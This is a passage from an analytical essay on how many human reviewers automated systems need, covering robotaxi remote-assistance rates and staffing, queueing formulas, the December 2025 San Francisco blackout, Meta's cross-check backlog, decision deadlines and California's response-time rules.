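Robotaxis should be the best place to test these formulas, because the companies record every interaction. The most direct figures are old and come from Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company. In November 2023, Cruise told CNBC that its cars needed human help about every four to five miles. It had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said the cars received remote assistance 2–4% of the time. If a car needs a person 3% of the time, its fan-out is 1/0.03, or about 33. Cruise assigned each person roughly half as many cars, which would leave its staff busy about half the time.

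Waymo has published its staffing but not its request rate. In February 2026 it had about 70 reviewers on duty worldwide at any given time for 3,000 vehicles, which each week drove more than four million miles in total and provided more than 400,000 rides. That is one reviewer for every 43 vehicles, though many would have been parked or charging. At an assumed average speed of 15 mph, four million miles a week means that about 1,600 cars were driving at any moment, or 23 for each reviewer, which is not so far from Cruise's ratio.

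The staffing figure puts a rough upper limit on how often the cars can request help. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. If they are busy half the time, as Cruise's staff seem to have been, they spend 5,880 hours on requests. If each request takes 30 seconds, they can handle about 706,000 a week, or one for every 5.7 miles and fewer than two per ride. This limit depends on these assumptions, and the actual rate could be much lower.

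The limit depends heavily on the handling time, which Waymo describes only as a matter of seconds. At 10 seconds per request, the reviewers could answer one request for every 1.9 miles the cars drive, and at one minute, one for every 11 miles. The cars resolve most requests before anyone answers, so some may take little or none of a reviewer's time, and the cars could be sending many more than the limit allows. The reviewers also include the Event Response Team, whose work on collisions takes time away from ordinary requests. The public figures are therefore not enough to tell whether Waymo's cars request help more or less often than Cruise's did.

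Senator Edward J. Markey asked companies in a letter how often their vehicles receive remote assistance, for example per mile or per trip, and in what share of sessions human input changed the vehicle's driving plan. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, according to his office. Aurora replied that the frequency varies. May Mobility called the figure confidential and argued that companies measure it in such different ways that comparisons could mislead. Nuro cited security and trade secrets. Waymo replied that the raw number of requests is "not material" to understanding how well its software performs.

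Waymo has a point about the raw number of requests, since a car that requests a second opinion while it keeps driving is not stuck. But Waymo could address this by publishing both the number of requests and the number of answers the cars used. It already tracks requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing. May Mobility's objection is a good argument for a standard definition, which would make the companies' figures comparable. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey wants the figures mainly as evidence of how autonomous the cars are, but they would be just as useful for estimating how many people a larger fleet will need.

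California regulators collect a related figure, the number of times a car stops for at least two minutes and cannot proceed without outside help. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) voluntarily disclosed this number for one power cut in San Francisco but maintained that the figures in its routine quarterly reports are confidential. The number of stops is also a poor measure of how often cars request help, because most requests end within seconds.

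The companies offer some evidence that their cars need remote help less often. Waymo told Markey that improvements to its software have "materially reduced" the number of requests per mile, and that it expects this to continue. Motional reported in its letter that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 involved getting around unusual stationary obstacles, and that this share dropped to about 6% after the cars became better at changing lanes and avoiding things.

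If the number of other interactions stayed the same, Motional's total fell by 89%. Out of every 100 interactions in 2022, 10 were of other kinds, and if those 10 now make up 94% of the total, the total is between 10 and 11. But Motional did not give the totals, and other kinds of interaction may have become more common, for instance because the cars now drive in harder places. The figure suggests that a company can nearly eliminate one common type of question by improving the software, but it is less informative about the strange, one-off situations that make up the rest.

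Waymo will need to greatly reduce reviewing time per mile if it wants to expand without hiring many more reviewers. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (Dimauro, 2026) reports that the company had 4,000 vehicles by October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf) gives an intermediate target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. At February's ratio of one reviewer to 43 vehicles, a fleet of 20,000 would need about 467 reviewers on duty at all times. Filling one position around the clock takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, so Waymo would have to employ nearly 2,000. To manage with 70 on duty, it would have to reduce reviewing time per mile by about 85%, assuming each car drives as far as before.

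Ride counts would be a poor measure of the reviewers' workload. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 357,000 a week. Its cars drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger. An empty car can still meet a blocked street and need a reviewer's help, so the number of reviewers has to keep up with all the driving, not just paid rides.

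### Software agents

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents and analysed the answers about 86 systems that organisations were using or piloting. It found that 68% of these systems run for at most 10 steps before a human intervenes. If each step counts as one decision, these systems have at least one intervention per 10 decisions, a hundred times the rate in the purchasing example.

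The comparison is a little unfair, because many of these interventions were probably not referrals. A system that drafts a reply to a customer and shows it to an employee has finished its task and may have met nothing unforeseen. Interviews by Pan and colleagues suggest that developers often gave up some capability to make their agents easier to control. The survey is therefore better evidence of how cautiously organisations used agents in 2025 than of how many cases their norms failed to cover. About 74% of the systems also relied mainly on people to evaluate how well they worked, which takes human time in addition to any referrals.

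Still, such a high rate need not overwhelm anyone if each agent has its own user to check its output, because the number of reviewers then grows with the number of agents. Some 92.5% of the systems served people rather than other software, and about a quarter had between tens of thousands and more than a million daily users. Review becomes difficult when one person runs many agents. If an agent takes 10 steps of 30 seconds each and then needs one minute of attention, its fan-out is 6, meaning that one person can attend to at most six such agents. A company with 1,000 of them would need at least 167 people.

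Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI agents on 750 cases from medical records in *READY or Not* and found that a more accurate agent does not necessarily need fewer reviewers. In one case, the agent must determine whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It searches the record, applies the clinical standard, and returns a verdict with a stated confidence. A policy then determines whether to accept the verdict or send it to a clinician. For each agent, the researchers chose the policy that required the least clinician review while meeting a target for the combined accuracy of agent and clinician, then checked it on cases they had set aside.

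OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate by themselves, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 needed review of 29.6%. For every 1,000 cases, GPT-5.4 would send clinicians 96 more than Sonnet 5, which is eight hours of extra work if each review takes five minutes.

The difference depends on how well each agent's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. An agent that mainly doubts its wrong answers can send a reviewer mostly mistakes, but an agent whose confidence means little has to send many correct answers too. The rule for when asking is worthwhile also requires this separation, because p_A is the probability of a mistake in the case at hand, and the agent can't use an average over all cases to decide which ones to refer.

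Both percentages seem high for such a modest target because Chatrath and colleagues required statistical evidence that the system would meet it on new cases, which calls for a margin of safety. If clinicians never made mistakes, reviewing a random 12% of GPT-5.4's cases would raise the average accuracy to 76%. The amount of review also depends on the assumed accuracy of the clinicians. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing agents than for predicting how many clinicians a hospital would need.

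The clinicians in this test also review finished work, which makes the referrals easier to count. Researchers can run an agent once, save its verdicts and test different policies on them. Referrals during a task are harder to predict, because the ruling changes what the agent does next. For example, if the purchasing manager approves the barter deal rather than rejecting it, the agent may later need to ask who should value the shelving and how to enter the exchange in the accounts.

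## Queues and sudden surges

The 1,000 purchasing agents produce 100 referrals an hour, which at five minutes each is enough work for 8.3 managers. If the company puts ten on duty, they can handle 120 cases an hour and have a sixth of their time to spare. Even so, about half of the referrals would have to wait because they would arrive when all ten managers were busy.

### Why waits grow before everyone is busy

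The referrals average one every 36 seconds, but they arrive irregularly. Ten minutes may pass with hardly any, and then a dozen may come in two minutes. A manager who has nothing to do at 10:00 cannot save that time for a rush at 10:20. The rush leaves a queue, which the managers can clear only with the capacity they don't need for new referrals. The less spare capacity they have, the longer the queue lasts and the more likely another rush is to begin before they clear it.

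Utilisation is the share of the reviewers' time that referrals take up:

ρ = λ / (c × μ)

where λ is the number of referrals per hour, c the number of reviewers, and μ the number of cases each reviewer can handle in an hour. In the simplest model of a single reviewer, the mean wait is the handling time multiplied by ρ/(1 − ρ). With five-minute cases, a reviewer who is busy half the time keeps people waiting five minutes on average. At 90% utilisation the wait is 45 minutes, and at 95% it is 95 minutes.

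For a team that shares one queue, the standard tool is the Erlang C formula, which the Danish mathematician A. K. Erlang published in 1917 for telephone exchanges. Let A = λ/μ, the number of reviewers that the work would occupy full-time. The probability that a new referral has to wait is

C = [A^c / (c! (1 − ρ))] / [Σ A^k / k! + A^c / (c! (1 − ρ))]

where the sum runs from k = 0 to c − 1, and

mean wait = C / (c × μ − λ)

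The denominator of the second formula is the team's spare capacity. As it shrinks towards zero, the wait grows without limit. Ten managers who can each handle 12 cases an hour would give these results:

| Referrals per hour | Utilisation | Chance of having to wait | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 4% | 2 seconds |
| 100 | 83% | 49% | 1.5 minutes |
| 114 | 95% | 83% | 8 minutes |
| 118 | 98% | 94% | 28 minutes |
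| 240 | 200% | Everyone waits | Grows for as long as the overload lasts |

Going from 100 referrals an hour to 114 makes the average wait more than five times as long, and adding another four more than triples it again. A company that tracks only how busy its managers are could easily miss this, since 95% and 98% look much alike. But because waits change so steeply, a small increase in staff can fix the problem if the company acts in time. At 114 referrals an hour, an eleventh manager would cut the average wait from eight minutes to less than two.

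At 240 referrals an hour, the managers fall behind by 120 cases every hour. An agent that refers a case after an hour of this will wait about an hour for an answer. If the volume then drops back to 100 an hour, the backlog of 120 shrinks by only 20 cases an hour, so it takes six more hours to clear.

The formula assumes that reviewers take cases in order, that nobody gives up waiting, and that handling times vary in a particular random way. If every case took exactly five minutes, waits would be roughly half as long. It also assumes that referrals arrive independently, so one agent's question doesn't make another's more likely. When this assumption fails, the formula's answers can be far too low.

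### Large teams and shared causes

When referrals arrive independently of one another, a large team needs proportionally less spare capacity than a small one. If an average of 100 arrive in an hour, the actual number typically differs from that by about 10, or 10%. With an average of 10,000, the typical difference is about 100, or only 1%, because many small random variations largely cancel out.

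Suppose the company grows to 10,000 agents and 1,000 referrals an hour. Ten separate teams of ten managers could handle these with a mean wait of 1.5 minutes. A single pool of 86 managers could keep the mean wait slightly shorter, since nobody would sit idle in one team while a queue formed in another. The company would save 14 salaries, and its managers would be busy 97% of the time instead of 83%.

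The pool has much less room for a general increase, though. If referrals rise by 5% everywhere, each small team receives 105 an hour and can still cope, but the pool receives 1,050, more than the 1,032 it can handle, and a backlog builds. The company assumed the variations would cancel out, but a shared cause pushes them all in the same direction.

A surge is many referrals at once from a shared cause. Suppose a large supplier goes bankrupt one morning while 600 of the original 1,000 agents have orders with it, and the purchasing code has no norm about bankrupt suppliers. If each agent refers its order, the ten managers will need five hours to answer them all, even if they do nothing else. AI agents are particularly prone to surges because agents that run the same model under the same norm base have the same gaps. A thousand human buyers would differ in experience and habits, and some would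 phone a colleague instead.

Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, studied how to staff a remote support centre when requests come in batches. In the arrangement they considered, a driverless car that predicts trouble ahead sends a description of its situation to the centre. Software there simulates several ways the next few moments could unfold, and different people give instructions for each, so an answer is ready whichever happens. A single car can therefore occupy many people at once. Standard staffing theory lets the number of arrivals and the number of staff grow together, but Daw and colleagues let the size of each batch grow with the staff instead. Larger centres then no longer need proportionally fewer staff, because a batch ten times as large needs about ten times as many people to clear it in the same time. They still found remote support much more efficient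 than a safety driver in every car. They also noted that large batches of work occur in disasters.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car first sends a request to remote assistance to confirm that it can cross safely. The cars usually keep making their own decisions after sending a request, but according to Waymo's filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, they wait until a reviewer has dealt with this one, which makes it a blocking referral. A power cut gives every car in the area the same reason to send such a request.

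The first traffic signals had failed by noon. Waymo told the regulator that its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours, but that confirmation requests began to rise well above normal at about 5 pm. Reviewers took longer than usual to answer, some cars stood waiting at dark intersections, and the traffic around them got worse. At about 5:55 pm the company suspended service and hurried to park its cars or call them back to their depots.

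Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Some cars stopped more than once, and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, later mistakenly reported the number of stops as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

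The figure is also not a count of unanswered requests for help. Waymo pointed out that some stops had other causes, such as erratic drivers, congestion from the power cut, or an ordinary wait behind another stationary vehicle. It added that telling whether a car needed the help it received can require an expert to examine the individual stop. This caution is reasonable, but only Waymo has the records to settle the matter, and it has not published the number of requests or how long they waited. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives also declined to say how long the cars had obstructed traffic, according to SFCTA.

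Waymo's first explanation, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. Confirming every crossing at 30 seconds each would have taken reviewers about 58 hours in total, or 50 minutes for each of the roughly 70 people Waymo had on duty worldwide two months later. That would probably have been manageable if spread over an afternoon, but Waymo blamed a "concentrated spike" in requests. Each answer may also have taken longer than usual, because a dark intersection full of confused drivers is hard to judge from camera images.

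#### What the city recorded

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the city's emergency services, identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the reports mentioned more than one vehicle. In seven incidents, stationary Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

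An ambulance that set out at 5:14 pm encountered a disabled Waymo car on the way and arrived 40 minutes late. At 5:32 pm, firefighters left for a fire near Grant Avenue, where another Waymo car blocked one of the units. A dispatcher called Waymo at 5:43 pm to have the car moved and was still on hold ten minutes later.

The dispatcher was using a hotline that Waymo runs for emergency services. City staff called it 31 times between about 3 pm and 8 pm and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor got through by texting the company's co-chief executive. According to SFCTA, Waymo attributed both the slow hotline and the slow remote assistance to the surge in requests from its cars. The overload therefore spread from the remote assistance queue to the hotline, which people would use to report that remote assistance had failed.

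SFMTA believes the count from these records is too low, because emergency staff had more urgent things to do than write reports about robotaxis. The agency also found it hard to separate the effects of the stranded cars from those of the power cut, which by itself greatly increased demand for emergency services. Emergency operators received about 40% more calls than on an average day, and most of the calls had nothing to do with driverless vehicles.

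Even so, the city's records complicate Waymo's timeline. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm had to move a Waymo car out of the way, more than two and a half hours before the surge in requests. Reports of problems peaked between 6 pm and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service. Some people may have reported problems late, but Waymo also let passengers finish their trips, so its cars kept reaching dark signals while the reviewers were still behind.

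#### Competing explanations

At first, it was not obvious that a queue was to blame. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut had also knocked out cellular networks, and treated the episode as a case of cars losing contact with their remote staff. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith considered this explanation and the possibility that the cars were rejecting the advice they received, but labelled all of this speculation. He also suggested that a company without a good system for sorting and assigning requests could suffer "spiraling delays", worse than the staff shortage alone would cause.

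Waymo's later account supports the queue explanation, since it describes late answers and does not mention lost connections. Smith also noticed in the pictures that some robotaxis were blocking others. Reviewers may then have to free the cars in a particular order, because answering the car at the back first achieves nothing, and a queue that treats each car separately does not account for that order. The wait itself was therefore making more work, which is a second reason the Erlang formula would have been too optimistic.

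Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the incident was an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. He said the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and thought the company should have suspended service as soon as the trouble started. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended Waymo's performance in *CA* (2026), a San Francisco Chronicle story reprinted by Mass Transit. He argued that the cars could have avoided the jams if Waymo had let them cross without the extra confirmation.

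Koopman and Riggs disagree less than it seems. Koopman argues that Waymo had too little capacity for the number of cars it kept on the road, and Riggs that the cars requested help too often. Fixing either problem would have shortened the queue. Riggs's remedy is cheaper, and the cars crossed thousands of dark signals, which suggests that they could handle most of them. But if a car wrongly classified a crossing as safe, nobody would be there to correct it, on an evening when other drivers were behaving unpredictably. Running fewer cars, as Koopman's criticism implies, would have left people without rides during a blackout, though at 5 pm the cars were already adding to the gridlock.

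#### What Waymo changed

Waymo said that it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had few cars, and that they had worked well in smaller power cuts. By the end of January 2026, it had set up internal alerts for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic signals, so that staff could respond sooner. It could also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, quotes Waymo's Chinmay Jain as saying that cars with this information "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights. SFCTA adds that the company gave its hotline staff more training and created a system for deciding which problems to deal with first.

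Waymo would not tell the city when it would increase its capacity to respond. Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who had called for the hearing, wanted it to expand its staff and have many more people on call for emergencies, The Voice of San Francisco reported. A company has reason to prefer preventing referrals to hiring for surges. In the purchasing example, it would need more than 20 managers to keep up with 240 referrals an hour, and most of them would have nothing to do on a normal day. But the blackout marker helps only with blackouts, and the alerts, as Waymo described them, respond to only one type of request, so they may not help with the next surge.

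On 18 November 2026, Waymo suspended service in San Francisco during a storm after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The company had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. It then stopped all service in the city from 4 am on 23 November, before the next storms arrived, and the mayor thanked it for the decision (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). This is close to what Koopman had recommended. Stopping early protects the reviewers from a surge of requests, whatever the cars might have asked, but only if somebody foresees the cause, so it would not help with a substation fire that starts without warning.

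### Meta's standing backlog

The queue in San Francisco lasted an evening. When the ordinary workload is too large for the staff, a queue forms every day, and this can go on for years if nobody outside the company can see it. Meta's cross-check programme, which leaves listed users' posts up until they have had an extra review, had such a backlog.

The Oversight Board's 2022 opinion on the programme reports that Meta took more than five days on average to reach a final decision on these posts. It took about 12 days for posts by users in the United States and about 17 days for those from Afghanistan and Syria. The longest delay recorded in the data Meta provided was 222 days. Meta's target for the first team in the process was 12 to 120 hours, depending on how serious the possible violation was.

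The averages are a little hard to reconcile. Users in the United States and Canada accounted for 42% of the posts under this kind of review. If most of those posts were American and took 12 days on average, they would account for nearly all of the five-day average, and Meta must have decided most posts from elsewhere quickly. The figures may also cover different periods. An average of five days is a poor guide to how long a particular post would wait.

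Meta told the Oversight Board that it had never intended to run a permanent backlog, and blamed limited capacity and growing volumes. It also said that the waiting posts were probably of low severity, because its reviewers took the more serious ones first. The Board replied that not all of the delayed posts were minor. Taking serious cases first is a sensible way to run an overloaded queue, but it doesn't add capacity. If serious cases keep arriving and take up nearly all of the reviewers' time, a minor one can wait almost indefinitely, which may explain a wait of 222 days.

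Its main example was the Brazilian footballer Neymar, who posted intimate images of another person without consent. The post stayed up for more than a day, and people viewed it 56 million times on Facebook and Instagram. Meta attributed the delay to a backlog. The Oversight Board found it hard to understand how such a post could have failed to reach the front of any queue that ranked cases by seriousness. This may be because Neymar posted the images in 2019, and Meta began ranking most of the queue by risk only in 2020, according to its *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*. The case is therefore better evidence of the harm a day's delay can do than of how the later system worked. Meta told the Board that a post gets most of its views while it is new, so a correct decision after five days comes too late to prevent most of them.

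Meta limited how long posts selected by its algorithm could wait for review. If no one reviewed a post within two to four days, the original decision took effect, usually a removal or a warning screen. This keeps the queue from growing indefinitely, but it lets some wrong decisions take effect without review. Of the selected posts that reviewers did reach, they found that about 70% to 80% broke no rule. The posts that timed out probably included many that broke no rule too, although the share may have been lower because reviewers started with the posts the algorithm ranked highest.

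Meta cleared the backlog for listed users in 2023. The Oversight Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report* gives a 96% reduction in resolution time for 90% of the cases created in the first half of 2023, compared with the second half of 2022. If the earlier average was still five days, this reduction would bring it to about five hours. This estimate is rough because the comparison leaves out a tenth of the cases, which may well be the slowest.

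Such a large improvement does not require 25 times as many reviewers. Once a team has worked through the accumulated cases, a small margin of spare capacity keeps waits short, as with the eleventh purchasing manager. A company can also shorten its queue by referring fewer cases, but the Board had asked Meta not to clear the backlog by having the algorithm select less content, and Meta agreed in its reply. Meta also promised targets for review times and contingency plans for events that suddenly increase the number of posts needing review. One option it promised to explore was letting the earlier decision take effect for listed users too during such surges. Politicians and celebrities would then face the same risk of mistaken removal as other users.

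According to Meta's report on the first half of 2025, the teams that run cross-check asked the Board that March how they could extend it to more users. As a result, Meta invested more in a system that has several people review the same post before a final decision. Both changes would add to the reviewers' work, and Meta had partly attributed the first backlog to growing volumes. The overview in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), which covers the following six months, does not mention cross-check. The Board had also asked Meta to publish average and median decision times by country and language every year. Meta agreed to work towards an annual report, but would not commit to including those figures.

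## Decisions with a deadline

To judge whether a referral is worth making, the agent has to compare how long a ruling will take with how long the case can wait. An eight-minute wait for the purchasing manager does no harm if the supplier will hold the boxes until Friday, but if a pipe has burst in the warehouse, the water keeps rising while the agent waits.

### Where the time goes

The delay of a single referral has five parts:

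D = t_send + t_queue + t_understand + t_decide + t_return

The agent sends the case, which waits in a queue until a reviewer is free. The reviewer then works out what is happening, decides what to do, and sends back an answer. Let D be the total time from sending the case to receiving the answer. Let T be the time left before harm occurs or the chance to act passes, minus the time the agent needs to carry out the ruling. The ruling can help only if D is shorter than T, or if the agent can safely wait as long as it takes.

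An agent can sometimes increase T. A car travelling at 30 mph reaches an obstruction 60 metres ahead in about 4.5 seconds, and it needs part of that time to brake. At 10 mph it would have about 13 seconds. If it stops somewhere safe, the deadline disappears. The purchasing agent can also increase T by asking the supplier for another day.

The agent rarely knows D or T exactly, so it has to work with the probability P that the ruling arrives in time. Let G be the expected saving from a timely ruling. If the ruling comes late, the agent falls back on some default, and F is the extra loss from that default compared with letting the agent decide by itself. Ignoring other costs of delay, the agent should refer the case if

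P × G − (1 − P) × F > cost of the reviewer's time

A timely ruling on the barter offer saves $120 and takes $10 of the manager's time. Suppose the supplier wants an answer within the hour, and that turning the offer down by default would cost the company $300 more on average than the agent's own decision. The agent should then refer the offer only if the manager has at least a 74% chance of answering in time. If the agent may decide alone when the hour is up, the $300 loss no longer applies and a chance of about 8% is enough. The default when nobody answers can therefore matter as much as how quickly people usually answer.

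### Milliseconds and seconds in robotaxis

Senator Edward J. Markey's inquiry into remote assistance produced figures for the first and last parts of the delay, when a signal is travelling over the network. The figures below come from his office and from Waymo.

| Company | One-way network delay |
|---|---|
| Waymo, from its American centres | Median of 150 ms |
| Waymo, from abroad | Median of 250 ms |
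| May Mobility | Usually 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to reviewer, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | 200 ms |
| Zoox | At worst 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | No figure given |

The senator had asked how long a person takes to begin dealing with a car's request, and how long the car takes to carry out that person's action. Waymo answered only with its "matter of seconds". Motional wrote that it assesses its reviewers partly on how long they take to connect to a car and resolve its request, so it has such figures, but it did not include them.

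Suppose that a Waymo reviewer is available immediately, takes four seconds to understand the scene and two to decide, and that signals take equally long in both directions. The whole referral then takes 6.3 seconds from an American centre, with the network accounting for 5% of that time, and 6.5 seconds from the Philippines, with the network accounting for 8%. Moving every reviewer to the United States would save a fifth of a second per referral now handled in the Philippines, whereas a display that let reviewers understand the scene one second sooner would save five times as much.

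The four and two seconds are assumptions, and the true times must vary a lot with the request. Checking whether a passenger has left something on the seat takes a glance. Suggesting a path around an obstacle takes longer, because a reviewer who was just helping a different car has to work out which lane this one is in, what is blocking it and which other vehicles are about to move. But network delay would make up most of the total only if people were implausibly fast. Even if a reviewer abroad needed just two seconds for everything, it would be a fifth of the total. When every reviewer is busy, as in the San Francisco power cut, the wait for one can be longer than all the other parts of the delay.

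Markey's office nevertheless treats network delay as a safety gap. It argues that a dangerous situation can arise within tenths of a second, and that a reviewer looking at an outdated picture may give advice that is no longer safe. It also cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make it dangerous to steer a vehicle remotely, but acknowledges that nobody has established what delay would make remote advice dangerous.

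The companies reply that the car does the driving and discards advice that no longer fits. Waymo says its cars handle collision avoidance by themselves, and that requests to reviewers are not meant to help with it. Motional's cars usually ask for advice while stationary or moving very slowly, and check their surroundings again when they carry out a plan. May Mobility says in its letter that it has controls that stop the system from executing expired commands.

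These safeguards work well against a change the car can recognise, such as a cyclist entering the suggested path. They are weaker when the car asks about something it cannot judge confidently itself. If it asks whether a bus ahead is loading children, it has little basis for rejecting a wrong or outdated answer. The Waymo car that passed a stopped school bus after receiving wrong information may be an example. Markey's office raises the possibility that the reviewer had an outdated picture, but this is unconfirmed, and a reviewer can also misread a current one.

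### Posts and trades

Decisions about a social media post are less urgent than decisions about a moving car, but each hour of delay lets more people see the post before anyone can correct it. X, formerly Twitter, relies on notes that users write and rate, and a note appears under a post only after it has received enough ratings. *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that research on X found a note takes 15 hours on average to appear, by which time the post has typically reached 80% of its audience.

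Faster notes would help a great deal. If views tail off exponentially, a post that reaches 80% of its audience in 15 hours reaches half of it in about six and a half, and a note that appeared after one hour would still be in time for 90% of its audience. Real posts do not follow such a neat curve, and the ones that spread fastest leave the least time for a note.

Meta has adopted a similar system in the United States and asked the Oversight Board where else to use it. In March 2026, the Board answered that notes may not work as Meta's primary defence against misinformation, and gave the delay in publishing them as one of the main reasons. Meta also confirmed that a note does not affect how widely a post is distributed, so the post keeps spreading while people decide on the note and afterwards.

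Automated trading leaves much less time. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million, about $10 million a minute. Its staff were at work and knew something was wrong, but they did not know what, and one attempted repair made the problem worse. Nearly all of the delay came from trying to find the cause, so a faster network would not have helped. Allowing staff to halt trading before they found the cause might have saved most of the money.

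Exchanges have some automatic protection against sudden price movements. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in a major stock-index futures contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. Five seconds was too short for anyone to examine the market and make a ruling, but people had decided beforehand what kind of price movement should trigger a pause.

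### When no answer can arrive in time

When a person can't rule in time, the simplest fallback is to pause, and robotaxis do this routinely. If a Motional car loses its connection during a referral, it moves to or stays in a safe position and comes to a controlled stop. A car that can stop safely by itself needs the reviewer's help to continue, not to avoid a crash, so Markey's office is only partly right to read this behaviour as an admission that the cars depend on timely information from people. But the office also points out that a car may need guidance to reach a safe place at all.

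The stopping place also has to remain safe. In August 2025 a driverless vehicle became stranded near an active grass fire close to Redwood City, California, and nobody could redirect it. A highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get into the vehicle and move it, according to *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the Office of Senator Dave Cortese. A safe stop therefore requires a place the agent can reach without help, and someone who can come for it if conditions change. Even a safe stop makes passengers late and leaves work undone.

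In the warehouse, doing nothing is the dangerous option. The agent could take a reversible step, such as closing the water valve, and then ask the manager which plumber to hire. This stops the damage and leaves the manager's choices open. It works only if the agent can operate the valve and knows what else the pipe supplies, because cutting off the fire sprinklers could be worse than the leak. Similarly, before deleting an old database table, a coding agent can rename it and wait a week. If another program still uses the table, that program will fail and somebody will complain, but the data will still be there.

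Reversible steps often become harder to reverse with time. A platform could slow the spread of a suspicious post until a reviewer has seen it, so that most of its potential audience would not have read it before the ruling. But if the post warns of a flood and the reviewer clears it two days later, the ruling comes too late to help the people who missed the warning. A temporary measure needs a deadline and a rule for what happens if no one has reviewed the case by then.

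The agent could also hire the first available plumber and let the manager review the decision afterwards. Later review can recover some losses, for instance by disputing an inflated bill, and it can expose a bad norm before another agent follows it. To do this, the manager needs a record of what the agent knew at the time, enough time to read it, and the power to change something. But review comes too late for harm that nobody can undo. In a case like Neymar's, people have already seen the images by the time a correct ruling comes the next day.

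Finally, the company can grant authority in advance, for example with a norm that lets an agent spend up to $10,000 without quotes to stop ongoing damage to company property. Whoever writes such a norm has to foresee a type of harm but not every event that could cause it. The norm covers a burst pipe, a broken skylight and accidents nobody has thought of, and it would have prevented the absurd result that the three-quote norm produced.

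The company needs a limit on total spending as well as on each agent's spending, and software that tracks the total. Otherwise, if a storm damaged property at many sites at once, 1,000 agents could each spend $10,000 within their authority and leave the company with a $10 million bill. Agents must also be able to recognise an emergency reliably, and the company has to watch for suppliers who learn to describe every order as an emergency.

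A manager with the authority to stop something also needs to know that it is acceptable to use that authority. A trader who halts a firm's orders over what turns out to be a harmless glitch may cost the firm a morning's business. If the firm punishes the trader for this, the next one will look for the cause before stopping the orders, as Knight's staff did.

### Rules on response times

American rules on remote assistance mostly limit how long emergency workers must wait for a company, and do much less to limit how long a car may wait for a reviewer. California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted the most detailed of these rules on 28 April 2026. Since 1 July, company staff have had to answer an emergency hotline within 30 seconds, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).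 The same limit applies to the voice link in each vehicle, which officials use when they are beside the vehicle.

The person who answers must have "situational awareness" of the vehicle. Without this condition, a company could meet the 30-second limit with a call centre that knows nothing about the car. Meeting both requirements still does not ensure that the car is moved.

Local emergency officials can also send companies an electronic order to keep out of an area. A company has two minutes from receiving the order to direct its vehicles to leave, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). One decision then covers every car in the area. The vehicles may still have difficulty leaving if they are stuck in traffic or waiting for advice.

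The rules require companies to report how many minutes a car was immobilised in a travel lane, but only if someone had to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. These reports would leave out nearly all of the long stops in the San Francisco power cut, and most of the delay that slow remote assistance can cause.

California's bill SB 1246 originally went much further. The March 2026 version, described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), would have required remote staff to respond immediately to all calls and incidents, with a $5,000 fine for each failure. Companies would have needed at least one remote worker for every three passenger vehicles and a technician at the scene within 10 minutes of a crash or a first responder's request. They would also have had to move an obstructing car within five minutes of detecting the obstruction if the car could still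 drive.

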